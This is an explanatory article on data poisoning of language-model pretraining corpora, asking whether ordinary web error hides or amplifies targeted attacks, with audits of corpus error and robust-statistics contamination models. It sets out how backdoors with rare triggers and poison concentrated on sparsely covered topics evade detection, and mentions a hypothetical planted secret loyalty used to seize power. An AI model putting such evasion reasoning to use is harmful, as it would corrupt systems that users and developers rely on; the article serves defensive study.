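# Ordinary error in web-scale training data as cover for targeted poisoning

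## Data poisoning, ordinary error and the idea of cover

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to it because they learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. They also learn from a great deal of text that is wrong by accident, because people misremember dates, scanners misread old journals and websites garble their own pages. This ordinary error may give cover to someone who plants false text. Whether it does depends largely on what "cover" means and how much text is involved.

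### The pretraining corpus

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token in a large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word. Modern pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers. Later stages use smaller and more carefully chosen data to turn the model into an assistant.

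Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages for anyone to use. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) describes it as the standard base for open corpora, whose makers start from the same archive and compete on how they filter it. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that a single crawl collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks.

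The Allen Institute for AI published the whole training corpus for Olmo 3, its family of language models, so anyone can see how the crawled data was filtered. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) started with 252.6 billion crawled documents, each roughly one web page. Automatic rules on length, spam, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix, which also includes academic papers and computer code, contains 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens.

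Nobody has read all of these documents, and at one minute each, a thousand people working full time would need about 32 years to get through that final mix. Readers would also need to know the facts to catch errors, such as the right dose of a drug to spot a wrong one. Developers use software to sort the documents instead. Olmo 3's quality filter, for example, scores each page by how closely it resembles a set of good examples, so a well-written page can score well even if it contains a false statement. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call manual curation infeasible at this scale. They add that the field has so far accepted lower quality in exchange for quantity, partly because neural networks cope well with noisy labels. Outsiders can rarely check the training data because few developers release it.

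### How ordinary error differs from poison

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" refers to nothing. Gizmodo reports that it may have started when software read straight across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls and joined two unrelated lines. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*, researchers found that GPT-3 reproduced the phrase while older models did not, and concluded that it had probably entered the training data through Common Crawl. The phrase has since appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

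Benign error is false, garbled or mislabelled training data that nobody planted in order to affect a model. The definition depends on purpose, so a health scam written to fool human readers counts as benign error, however malicious its author. The background rate is the share of documents that contain benign error, either in the whole corpus or in one slice of it, such as the documents that share a topic, source or phrase.

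Readers can't tell from an error alone whether it was deliberate. A wrong boiling point, for example, looks the same whether someone typed it by mistake or on purpose. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American and allied agencies, warns that data from third parties may be inaccurate "either unintentionally or through malicious intent", and much of its advice applies to both.

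Coherence is a better clue. Ordinary errors tend to vary, so one page may date a battle ten years too early while another dates it three years too late. The NSA guidance distinguishes random error, which "balances out on the average", from bias, which distorts a result systematically. Planted documents work like bias because they all push the model toward the same result. Carlini and colleagues similarly observe that large neural networks are resilient to random noise but learn targeted mistakes from minuscule amounts of adversarial noise. Still, coherence does not prove intent, because ordinary errors can also be copied. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is the same in every copy, and thousands of sites can repeat the same popular myth.

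The microscopy error was an accident, so although it appears on particular inputs, nobody chose them. A poisoner does choose the inputs, and that choice greatly affects how hard the attack is to detect.

### Indiscriminate and targeted attacks

Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls availability poisoning, aims to make the whole model worse. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, seems to be an example. Futurism reported that its members hope AI companies' crawlers will collect enough bad data to sabotage the companies' models. NIST notes that developers can usually detect this kind of attack because the damage lowers the model's scores on standard performance measures.

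Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's behaviour on chosen inputs while leaving its behaviour on other inputs unchanged. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes this using two distributions of inputs, one on which the attacker wants the model to go wrong and one on which its performance should stay the same. The chosen inputs can share a topic. In experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the planted text favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and there was no reason for it to affect answers about anything else.

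A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger, which may be a word, a sentence or a style of writing. It is simpler to treat backdoor attacks as targeted poisoning in which the chosen inputs are those that contain the trigger, although surveys such as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) list them as a third category beside indiscriminate and targeted attacks. Researchers measure them by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, but studies count it differently. A developer who does not know the trigger has little reason to include it in a test, so a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary evaluation.

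This is why targeted attacks cause more concern than vandalism. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note its publisher calls rough, considers an extreme case in which an attacker plants a secret loyalty in an advanced AI system, which later helps the attacker seize power. The evidence so far concerns much smaller effects. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining looked only at the text chatbots produce, not the actions AI agents take. It says pretraining deserves attention because a stranger can reach the corpus by putting text on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access to part of the developer's pipeline. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and suggested that earlier research had skipped the question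 of how an attacker would get text into one.

### A billion documents, ten million errors, 250 plants

In a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents with a background error rate of 1%, ten million documents contain benign errors, and an attacker has added 250 poisoned ones.

The first two figures are illustrative. A billion documents is realistic for a web corpus. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) puts RefinedWeb, which is widely used, at about 968 million documents, and C4, an older corpus, at about 365 million. The 1% is for easy arithmetic, and any true figure would depend heavily on what counts as an error.

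The 250 comes from a pretraining experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), where that many documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of four sizes. Applying the number to a billion documents extrapolates beyond the experiment, whose largest corpus held 260 billion tokens. At Olmo 3's average document length, that is about 170 million documents, or about a sixth of the example's size. Anthropic, which took part in the work, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

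Two measures describe the size of an attack. The poison count is the number of planted documents, here 250. The poison rate is planted data as a share of the corpus, here 0.000025%, or one document in four million. Some studies compute the rate over tokens instead of documents, so rates from different papers are not always directly comparable. The same count becomes a lower rate as the corpus grows, so 250 documents in a corpus of ten billion would be one tenth of the rate here. Souly and colleagues found that the success of their attacks depended largely on the count, not the rate.

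The count in the example includes only documents that reach training. An attacker would have to post many more, because crawlers miss some pages and filters discard others.

For every planted document, there are 40,000 that are bad by accident. Someone who reads 10,000 documents at random should expect to see about 100 bad ones, and has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of seeing even one that was planted.

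### Two meanings of cover

The idea that ordinary error gives cover to poison conflates two claims, that error makes poison harder to detect and that it makes the data easier to poison.

The first claim, about detection, is that background error hides poison, so a defender who looks at the data cannot tell that any is there, or cannot distinguish the planted documents from those with accidental errors. The second, about effect, is that background error makes a given amount of poison more harmful, so 250 planted documents do more damage in a dirty corpus than in a clean one.

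Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose that the ten million errors are scattered across every subject, and that the 250 planted documents train the model to respond to a backdoor trigger that occurs nowhere else in the corpus. A reviewer looking for bad documents in general would find far more ordinary errors than planted documents, so the errors hide the poison quite well. But none of the errors contains the trigger, and it is hard to see how a wrong date on a history page would help the model learn what the trigger means.

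Suppose instead that the attacker wants the model to repeat a false claim about an obscure drug, and that 150 of the corpus's 400 documents on the drug already make the same mistake by accident. Those 150 may well help the attacker, since they expose the model to the false claim more often and the true one less often. But they provide poor cover, because the planted documents bring the total on the drug to only 650, which one person could read in a couple of days. The error near the planted text is what matters in either case, and the overall background rate of 1% is a poor guide to it.

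Background error could even hinder the attacker. If the accidental mistakes about the drug contradict one another and the planted claim, they might make the model less likely to learn that claim.

How well ordinary error hides poison depends on the defender's tools and knowledge of what the data normally looks like, while how much error strengthens poison depends on how the model learns. A better detector would therefore weaken only the first kind of cover.

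### What a defender can do

A defender has three options: detect that poison is present, find it and remove it, or train the model so that the poison does not matter. Published classifications of defences are similar. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides defences into those that remove suspicious samples before training, those that limit the effect of poison during training, and those that inspect the model or its inputs afterwards.

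Noticing that data has been poisoned is the most modest goal, because it requires only a yes-or-no answer. The evidence might come from the corpus or from odd behaviour in the finished model. A yes is useful even if nobody can identify the poisoned documents, because the developer can then withhold the model, return to an older crawl or investigate further.

Finding the documents is much harder, and in the example, a filter that wrongly discards 1% of the good documents loses almost ten million of them. But the filter may not have to be perfect. In the experiment behind the figure of 250, a hundred planted documents were too few to work, so a defender who caught 150 of the 250 might have stopped the attack, at least until the attacker planted more. The NSA guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribes no method. Anthropic is a little more hopeful about the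 defender's position, reasoning that the attacker has to commit to the planted text first and the defender can study the data and the model afterwards.

Some training methods limit the effect of poison without having to locate it. One approach that NIST describes is to divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote, so that a few planted documents can corrupt only a few votes. Another is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the result, though NIST warns that it may make the model less accurate. How well background error hides the poison makes no difference to these defences. The second kind of cover could still weaken them, because a model that has learned from a great deal of error may need less poison to change its behaviour.

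## How much error web corpora contain and where it sits

The 1% background rate in the example was an assumption, and there is no good measurement to replace it. Even for well-known open corpora such as Dolma 3 (the corpus behind Olmo 3), FineWeb and DCLM, there seems to be no published estimate of how many documents contain a false statement. Auditors have mostly counted things that are easier to recognise, such as copied pages, spam and machine-generated text. The few who have looked for factual errors studied smaller, cleaner collections.

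### Factual error

The best figure comes from Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training data. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from the English edition and had a language model search the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradicted them. The model flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because the model may have missed some contradictions.

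Some of the 23 contradicted facts may be true, because when two articles disagree about a date, one of them is usually right. But this method can't catch a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

The error rate also depends on whether we count facts or documents. Suppose each fact has an independent 3.3% chance of contradicting another. An article with 20 facts would then have about a 50% chance of containing at least one contradictory fact. If only half of the contradictory facts were false, the article would still have about a 28% chance of containing a false one. So if a single false fact makes a document bad, the background rate of bad documents could be far higher than 1%, even on a site that volunteers constantly correct.

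An older audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021), found that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten test sets that researchers use to compare models. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people checked them. The figure matches the one for Wikipedia by coincidence, and it is weak evidence about prose on the web because it measures errors in the labels of curated datasets.

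Two recent projects have graded web text for accuracy more directly. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to count the incorrect factual claims in each document for part of ClimbMix, a web corpus of 553 million documents. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to label 23.6 billion documents for technical correctness, on a five-step scale from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". Both projects graded documents to select good training data, not to estimate an error rate. Labels like these could be used for a rough estimate, but any mistakes by the grading model would affect the result.

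### Copies, spam and machine-generated text

Duplicate pages are very common in raw crawls. Hojel and colleagues started with 248.4 billion pages from 101 Common Crawl archives, and removing exact duplicates eliminated 63% of them. Much of this duplication comes from Common Crawl visiting the same pages repeatedly, but about a third of the pages within a single crawl were also surplus copies. When Ettinger and colleagues built Dolma 3, they found that exact duplicates made up 24% of the documents within crawls, and 43% of the remaining documents across all the crawls.

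Published corpora can also contain many duplicates. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar and colleagues (2023) analysed ten corpora and found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates.

The measured rate of duplication rises with the amount of text an auditor compares. *PUFFER* (2026) describes a tool for finding near-duplicates and reports a test on documents from the Dolma 3 pool that arrived in successive releases. The tool removed about 2% of the first release but about 40% of releases near the hundredth, because it had far more earlier text to match them against. An auditor who checked one release alone would have missed most of the duplicates.

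Copying can turn one person's mistake into hundreds of identical ones, as happened with "vegetative electron microscopy".

In the most detailed recent audit of spam, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) studied the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, the multilingual version of FineWeb. An AI agent searched for systematic defects, and a native speaker judged samples of its findings without knowing where each document came from. The largest defect was a content farm, a network of sites that publish low-quality text in bulk. Its 1.4 million machine-generated documents had all passed the corpus's filters, and they made up 5.32% of the corpus and 12.3% of its words. The agent's other findings, mostly adult spam and Czech text labelled as Slovak, each covered less than 0.4% of documents.

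The native speaker also judged a random control group of 25 documents and found two of them (8%) defective, but that sample is too small to give a reliable background rate. "Defective" meant junk or the wrong language, so a fluent Slovak page full of false claims would have counted as fine.

Text from language models is now much more common than any of these kinds of spam. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected the results for the software's known errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. This isn't an error rate either, because AI-generated text can be accurate and the figure includes pages that people wrote and AI only edited. But if a few popular models write a large share of new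 pages, the errors in those pages may be more alike than the errors of millions of separate human authors.

Machine translation was already widespread before chatbots. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion sentences that had a translation somewhere on the web and found that 57.1% of them existed in three or more languages. These sentences tended to be short and simple, which the paper takes as a sign that software had translated them in bulk. The sample left out sentences with no translation, so 57.1% is not the machine-translated share of the whole web.

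### Four kinds of benign error

How much cover these errors give depends on how many there are and whether they are consistent with one another. On that basis, benign errors fall into four kinds.

Scattered garbling is text that software has damaged. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that Google's patent site was the largest source of tokens in C4. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google machine-translates such patents into English. Many older patents were scanned from paper, and in some cases software misread the scan and then translated the result. Damage like this usually differs from page to page, so it doesn't push a model toward any particular belief.

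Independent factual slips are mistakes that different authors make separately. When Semnani and colleagues sorted the contradictions in a larger set of Wikipedia facts, 54.7% were disagreements about numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. Different authors rarely make the same slip about a fact, and correct statements of it will often outnumber the wrong ones.

Shared misconceptions are false claims that many people repeat in the same form. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) gives as examples the claims that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained and that handwriting reveals personality. Both claims are still easy to find online, as are pages that debunk them.

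Accidental correlations are patterns that arise from how a dataset was assembled. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found an example in datasets for training software to recognise AI-written scientific papers. The human papers had kept the line breaks from their PDF files, while the AI-written ones were single blocks of text. Line breaks and three other formatting features separated the two groups almost perfectly. Re-wrapping the lines of AI-written abstracts, without changing a word, reversed 20–27% of one public detector's correct decisions. No document in such a dataset needs to be false, so a background rate, which counts bad documents, would miss the problem.

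Shared misconceptions and accidental correlations resemble poison most closely, because many documents shift the model's output in the same direction on the same inputs. A popular myth about a drug repeats one false claim across dozens of pages, and an attacker who wanted the model to repeat that claim would plant similar pages. An accidental correlation ties a feature of the input to a particular output, as a backdoor does, and researchers call strong cases natural backdoors.

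The audits have mostly counted the kinds of error that look least like poison. There are good figures for duplicates and spam, and a reasonable one for contradictions in Wikipedia. No one appears to have counted how many documents in any pretraining corpus repeat a shared misconception, or how many accidental correlations a corpus contains.

### Variation between slices

A corpus-wide error rate is also very weak evidence about any one part of the corpus. If all 400 documents about an obscure drug were wrong, they would add only 0.00004 percentage points to the error rate of a billion-document corpus.

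Measured rates vary widely. The Slovak content farm was 5.32% of the corpus overall, but it was nearly absent from crawls before 2022 and made up 38.7% of one crawl in 2023. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by centrality, meaning how many important sites link to them. On the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. On the least central, which include small businesses and personal pages, 27.5% did. The gap hardly changed when they adjusted for language, page length and type of web address.

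Individual platforms differ even more. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) collects earlier estimates of AI-generated text, which range from about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 to roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. The estimate for new English Wikipedia articles is over 5%. These studies used different detectors and covered different periods, which could explain small differences between the estimates but probably not a sixteenfold gap.

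Error rates also vary by language, even among widely used ones. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2021) hand-checked about 100 sentences for each language or language pair in several multilingual datasets. In CCAligned, a collection of translated sentences from the web, 66% of the English–Portuguese sample was correct, but only 36% of the English–Italian sample was. For some languages in the audit, less than 20% was correct.

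Comparing error rates between topics would be the most useful way to judge how well ordinary error hides poisoning. Semnani and colleagues found contradictions more often in Wikipedia's history articles than in its mathematics articles, which fits the large share of wrong dates. But a poisoner often chooses between a topic that many pages cover and one that few do, and the evidence on how error rates differ between those is only indirect.

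Coverage varies by topic. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports counts of medical terms in The Pile, an older open corpus. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, while names of specific medications were among the rarest. A false page about depression therefore competes with a lot of other text, but a handful of pages that copy one another could make up much of what the corpus contains about a rarely mentioned drug.

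There is also some evidence on disputed topics. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes a competition in which search systems looked for answers to health questions, such as whether to put ice on a burn, in an unfiltered version of C4 with over a billion pages. NIST assessors judged the top results for 35 questions and found at least one harmful page, meaning one that favours the wrong answer, for 32 of them.

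On the questions where harmful pages turned up, the results of ordinary keyword search were slightly more similar to a list of the most harmful pages (scoring 0.144) than to an ideal list of helpful ones (0.122). These similarity scores are not error rates. The assessors saw only pages that search systems had ranked highly, and the organisers had deliberately made half of the questions about treatments that don't work. Still, the result suggests that a low error rate across the corpus would not apply to every question in it.

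A proper comparison would check random samples of documents on a well-covered topic and a sparsely covered one for false claims. No one seems to have published such an audit of a pretraining corpus.

### How reliable the audits are

Software that looks for errors raises many false alarms. Semnani and colleagues' system flagged 44 Wikipedia facts, and human checkers confirmed only about half of those flags. The native speaker who checked the seven Slovak findings did not confirm one of them, a supposed farm of machine-translated pages, because only 7% of its sampled documents were defective.

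General-purpose models have trouble finding errors even in edited text. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on articles from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, without letting it look anything up. Of the sentences it flagged, 41.7% contained an error, and it caught 46.1% of all the sentences that contained one. In text where errors are rarer than in the test, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

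Mistakes like these also distort comparisons between slices. Visokay and colleagues found that one of their two main detectors raised fewer false alarms than the other on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. An auditor with only one detector could mistake its errors for a real difference between government and commercial pages, so the corrected estimates from Visokay and colleagues deserve more trust than a simple count of flagged pages.

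Human judges disagree too, though how much depends on the task. Hojel and colleagues asked six people to sort documents by topic, type, depth of reasoning and education level. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Average agreement between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. The judges didn't rate technical correctness, so the study doesn't show how well people would agree about that.

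Agreement on facts can be much higher. *SMOL* (2025) describes a review of 584 AI-written documents in which three people rated each one for accuracy and cited sources for their ratings. Kappa for each pair of raters was between 0.82 and 0.87. The obstacle is labour. In the health competition, the assessors got through only 35 of 50 questions before they ran out of time, and the organisers suspect that one reason was that web pages are hard to read as extracted text.

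Checking is slow, so samples are small and the estimates are imprecise. The 8% defect rate for Slovak has a confidence interval that reaches 25%. Even the Wikipedia estimate, the most careful of the factual ones, has an upper limit three times its lower one. Detecting poison as a rise in the number of bad documents would require far more precision. In a corpus of a billion documents, an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points is a million documents, or 4,000 times the 250 that the attacker planted.

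## Statistical models of contaminated data

How much damage bad documents can do depends on who put them there and what else those people could see or change, as well as on how many there are. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1960s, in a field called robust statistics. Kamath (2025) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that the causes of contamination range from a curator's innocent mistakes to deliberate data poisoning, and that the same mathematics can describe both. A contamination model is a mathematical statement of how much of the data may be corrupt, who corrupts it and what they know.

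### The main models

Most models start from a clean distribution P, from which honest documents come as independent random draws. (Web corpora fit this only loosely, because copied pages are not independent.) In Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the learner instead receives draws from

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where Q is any distribution the adversary likes. Each document comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, and nothing marks which is which. The adversary can add data but cannot delete or alter any. They may know P and the learner's method perfectly, but they have to settle on Q before anyone draws the sample.

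Total variation contamination allows the adversary to delete data as well as add it. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* writes the contaminated distribution as P − εL + εQ, where the adversary removes a share ε of the clean distribution P, distributed as L, and replaces it with the same amount of Q. The result can be any distribution within total variation distance ε of P, so no event's probability changes by more than ε. This model would suit an attacker who could both post a false claim and take down the pages that correct it.

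In both of these models the adversary is oblivious, meaning that they never see the sample. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. Under strong contamination, the adversary reads all n honest documents and replaces up to εn of them with anything they choose. Learning theorists call a very similar model nasty noise, and in some versions the exact number of replacements is random, at around εn.

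Malicious noise, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, falls between the two. Documents arrive one at a time, and with probability ε the adversary may replace the new one. The adversary knows the earlier documents but not the later ones, and cannot choose which documents they are able to replace.

Someone who posts text on the web mostly adds data. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) note in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that security researchers usually use "data poisoning" to mean the add-only, adaptive model. Web poisoning fits this model only approximately. Graf and colleagues study outsiders who insert text into existing web pages, which is addition if we count passages but replacement if we count documents. A web attacker also sees less than a fully adaptive adversary, because they can read old crawls but have to post before the next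 one.

### Random label noise as a model of benign error

Random classification noise is the standard model of benign error. Each training example consists of an input and a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", and every label has the same probability η, below one half, of being flipped by chance rather than by an adversary.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains why learners cope so well with randomly flipped labels. If each label is flipped with probability η, a rule that is wrong on a share r of inputs will disagree with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)r. When η is 10%, a rule that is wrong 5% of the time seems to be wrong 14% of the time, and one that is wrong 20% of the time seems to be wrong 26% of the time. The flips don't change the ranking of the rules, so a learner with enough data will still choose the better one.

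When an adversary corrupts the data, some error remains no matter how much data the learner has. If the learner must give a fixed answer to each input, the best error it can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, or about 1% and 2% when η is 1%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that sometimes answering at random lowers these figures to about 0.5% and 1.5% for learners that must handle any distribution of inputs.

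Random label noise is a fair model of scattered garbling and independent factual slips, two of the four kinds of benign error in web text. It doesn't fit the other two, shared misconceptions and accidental correlations, as well because they make many documents wrong in the same way. Massart noise, a looser model, lets the probability of a flipped label vary from input to input, so some parts of the data can have higher error rates than others. But it requires that probability to stay below one half for every input, so it can't represent a topic on which most pages repeat a myth.

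### Equivalences between the models

Seeing the sample appears to give an adversary a big advantage. Suppose an algorithm counts the ones in a long list of coin flips and answers "yes" only if the count is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can barely change the chance of a "yes" because they can't predict the exact count. An adaptive adversary can count the ones and adjust the total to get whichever answer they want.

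Blanc and colleagues, who give a version of this example, also found a simple remedy. The learner collects a much larger sample than it needs, lets the adversary corrupt it, and then runs the algorithm on a random part of it. Because the adversary doesn't know which part the learner will use, adjustments tailored to the whole sample mostly fail. They used this method to prove that adaptive and oblivious adversaries who only add data are equivalent up to polynomial factors. If an algorithm succeeds with n documents against an oblivious adversary, a modified version succeeds about as well against an adaptive one, using a number of documents polynomial in n and in the logarithm of the number of possible documents.

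Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to every type of corruption, including deletion and replacement. They point out that, in principle, a developer therefore gains very little by hiding a dataset from attackers.

However, their proof requires a sample that grows with the fourth power of n, the size of the subsample the algorithm receives. Even ignoring the other factors in the requirement, a corpus of a billion documents would leave the algorithm with a subsample of only about 180. A better proof might reduce the extra data needed but could not eliminate it. They show this with the task of estimating how many different items a source produces, which takes roughly √k samples when an oblivious adversary deletes data and roughly k when an adaptive one does, where k is the number of possible items. The theorem therefore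 settles a question of principle but doesn't show that developers can ignore the difference between the two adversaries at realistic sizes.

Malicious and nasty noise also differ in that the adversary chooses which examples to replace only under nasty noise, though it replaces about the same number under both. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that how much this choice matters depends on which distributions of inputs the learner must handle. When it must handle any distribution, nasty noise is no harder in the sense that if a fast algorithm can learn a problem under malicious noise, a fast algorithm can also learn it under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with an extra error of about η.

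If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, a fast algorithm can learn some problems under malicious noise at a certain rate, but no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on them under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output stays the same if someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. The problems with large gaps are artificial, since the proof builds them out of cryptographic functions, and it is unclear whether anything similar arises when a model learns from text.

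The models are even closer for the simpler task of deciding which of two known distributions produced some data. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) proved that total variation contamination at rate ε is no harder than Huber contamination at rate 2ε, apart from a constant factor in the amount of data. Adversaries gain almost nothing by being adaptive. The paper also shows that in some cases, underestimating ε even slightly makes the standard test no better than guessing, which is a concern when nobody has a good estimate of the background rate.

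Together, these results suggest that what an attacker can see usually matters less than how much data they can add and where they put it.

### What 1% contamination does to a median and a mean

A small example shows how much the choice of method matters. Take numbers from a unit Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let an adversary add 1% contamination. To push the median as far to the right as possible, the adversary places all the planted numbers far out on the right. The new median is the point t with half of all the numbers to its left. All of those are clean, so

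(1 − 0.01)Φ(t) = 0.5,

where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve to the left of t. This gives Φ(t) ≈ 0.505 and t ≈ 0.013. The median therefore moves by about 0.013 standard deviations at most, and it makes no difference whether the planted numbers are 10 or 10 million.

The mean has no such limit. If every planted number is 1,000, the mean moves from 0 to 10, and if every one is a million, it moves to 10,000. Kamath notes that a single corrupt number can move the mean of a sample as far as the adversary wants.

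An adversary who can replace data shifts the median about twice as far. They move 1% of the numbers from the left side to the right, so the equation becomes Φ(t) − 0.01 = 0.5, and t is about 0.025.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the error caused by contamination. The median's error is at most a constant times (1/√n + ε), where the first term comes from sampling and the second from contamination. With a billion numbers, the first term is about 0.00003, while the second is still 0.01. No other estimator can do fundamentally better, because an adversary can take two bell curves with slightly different centres and contaminate each so that the results are identical, which makes it impossible to tell which curve was the original.

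The 0.013 also depends on knowing that the clean data follow a bell curve. According to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a defender who knows only that the standard deviation is at most 1 can't guarantee an error much smaller than √ε, which is 0.1 at 1% contamination. A defender who knows nothing about the clean data can't guarantee any finite error for the mean, because an extreme value could be either planted or genuine.

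Language models add the difficulty of high dimension, because training fits billions of parameters at once. When a centre with d coordinates is estimated by taking the median of each coordinate separately, the small errors can add up to about ε√d. At 1% contamination and a million coordinates, that is about 10 standard deviations. An older method, Tukey's median, avoids this growth but is too slow to compute in more than a few dimensions. In 2016 two groups, one of which included Kamath, published the first fast methods whose error depends little or not at all on the number of dimensions. These methods check whether the data vary more in some direction than clean data should, so they need a good description of clean data. Such a description is easy to give for a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable one for accurate web text.

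### Why a small average error is no comfort

All of these bounds concern a total or an average over all the data, but a targeted attacker doesn't care about the average. In the example of 250 planted documents in a corpus of a billion, the poison rate ε is 0.000025%. A learner that met the best nasty-noise guarantee for fixed answers would produce a model with an average error of at most 2ε, or 0.00005%. If questions about the obscure drug make up 0.00004% of all inputs, the same share as its 400 documents have of the corpus, the model could get every one of them wrong and still meet the guarantee.

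Poison that is negligible across the corpus can be a large part of one slice. If a slice makes up a share s of the clean data and the attacker puts everything into it, the poison rate inside the slice is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)s).

For the drug this comes to 250 out of 650 documents, or 38%. Another 150 were already wrong by accident, so 400 of the 650 are false, or 62%. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that once contamination reaches one half, an adversary can make any two distributions look the same. The documents about the drug exceed that threshold, so no method can guarantee anything from the data alone.

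A backdoor is the extreme case. When the trigger occurs nowhere in the clean data, s is zero and every document in the slice is poison.

The difference comes from the adversary's freedom to choose a slice of the data. Diochnos considers a weaker adversary, who can flip only randomly selected labels, and shows that learning by picking the best-fitting rule is no harder than under random flips. If η is below one half, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones in any large slice. Web poisoners don't face this restriction because they choose their own subject.

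### A model with two layers of error

The models so far do not separate accidents from attacks. Huber's Q, for example, covers everything that didn't come from P, whatever the cause. To keep the two apart, we can give each its own term:

(1 − ε₀ − ε₁)P + ε₀B + ε₁Q.

P is now the distribution of accurate documents, B the distribution of documents with benign error, and Q the distribution of poison. In the example, the background rate ε₀ is 1% and the poison rate ε₁ is 0.000025%.

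Imagine a defender who knows P exactly and has unlimited data, so that they know the mixture exactly too. Suppose they can also recognise bad documents, so they know the total rate ε₀ + ε₁. Subtracting the accurate documents leaves ε₀B + ε₁Q. The defender would like to split this into its two parts, but there is a second explanation for it. Let

B′ = (ε₀B + ε₁Q) / (ε₀ + ε₁).

B′ is the distribution of all the bad documents, combining B and Q. A corpus with benign error B′ at rate ε₀ + ε₁ and no poison has the same distribution as the poisoned corpus. Without some assumption about what benign error looks like, no test can distinguish the two corpora, and the most anyone can learn from the data is the total rate, ε₀ + ε₁.

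In the drug example, a reader goes through the 650 documents and finds that 250 are right and 400 repeat the same false claim. Those 400 could all be accidents, all be planted, or be a mix, such as 150 accidents and 250 planted. If the planted documents look like the accidental ones, rereading them won't reveal which is the case.

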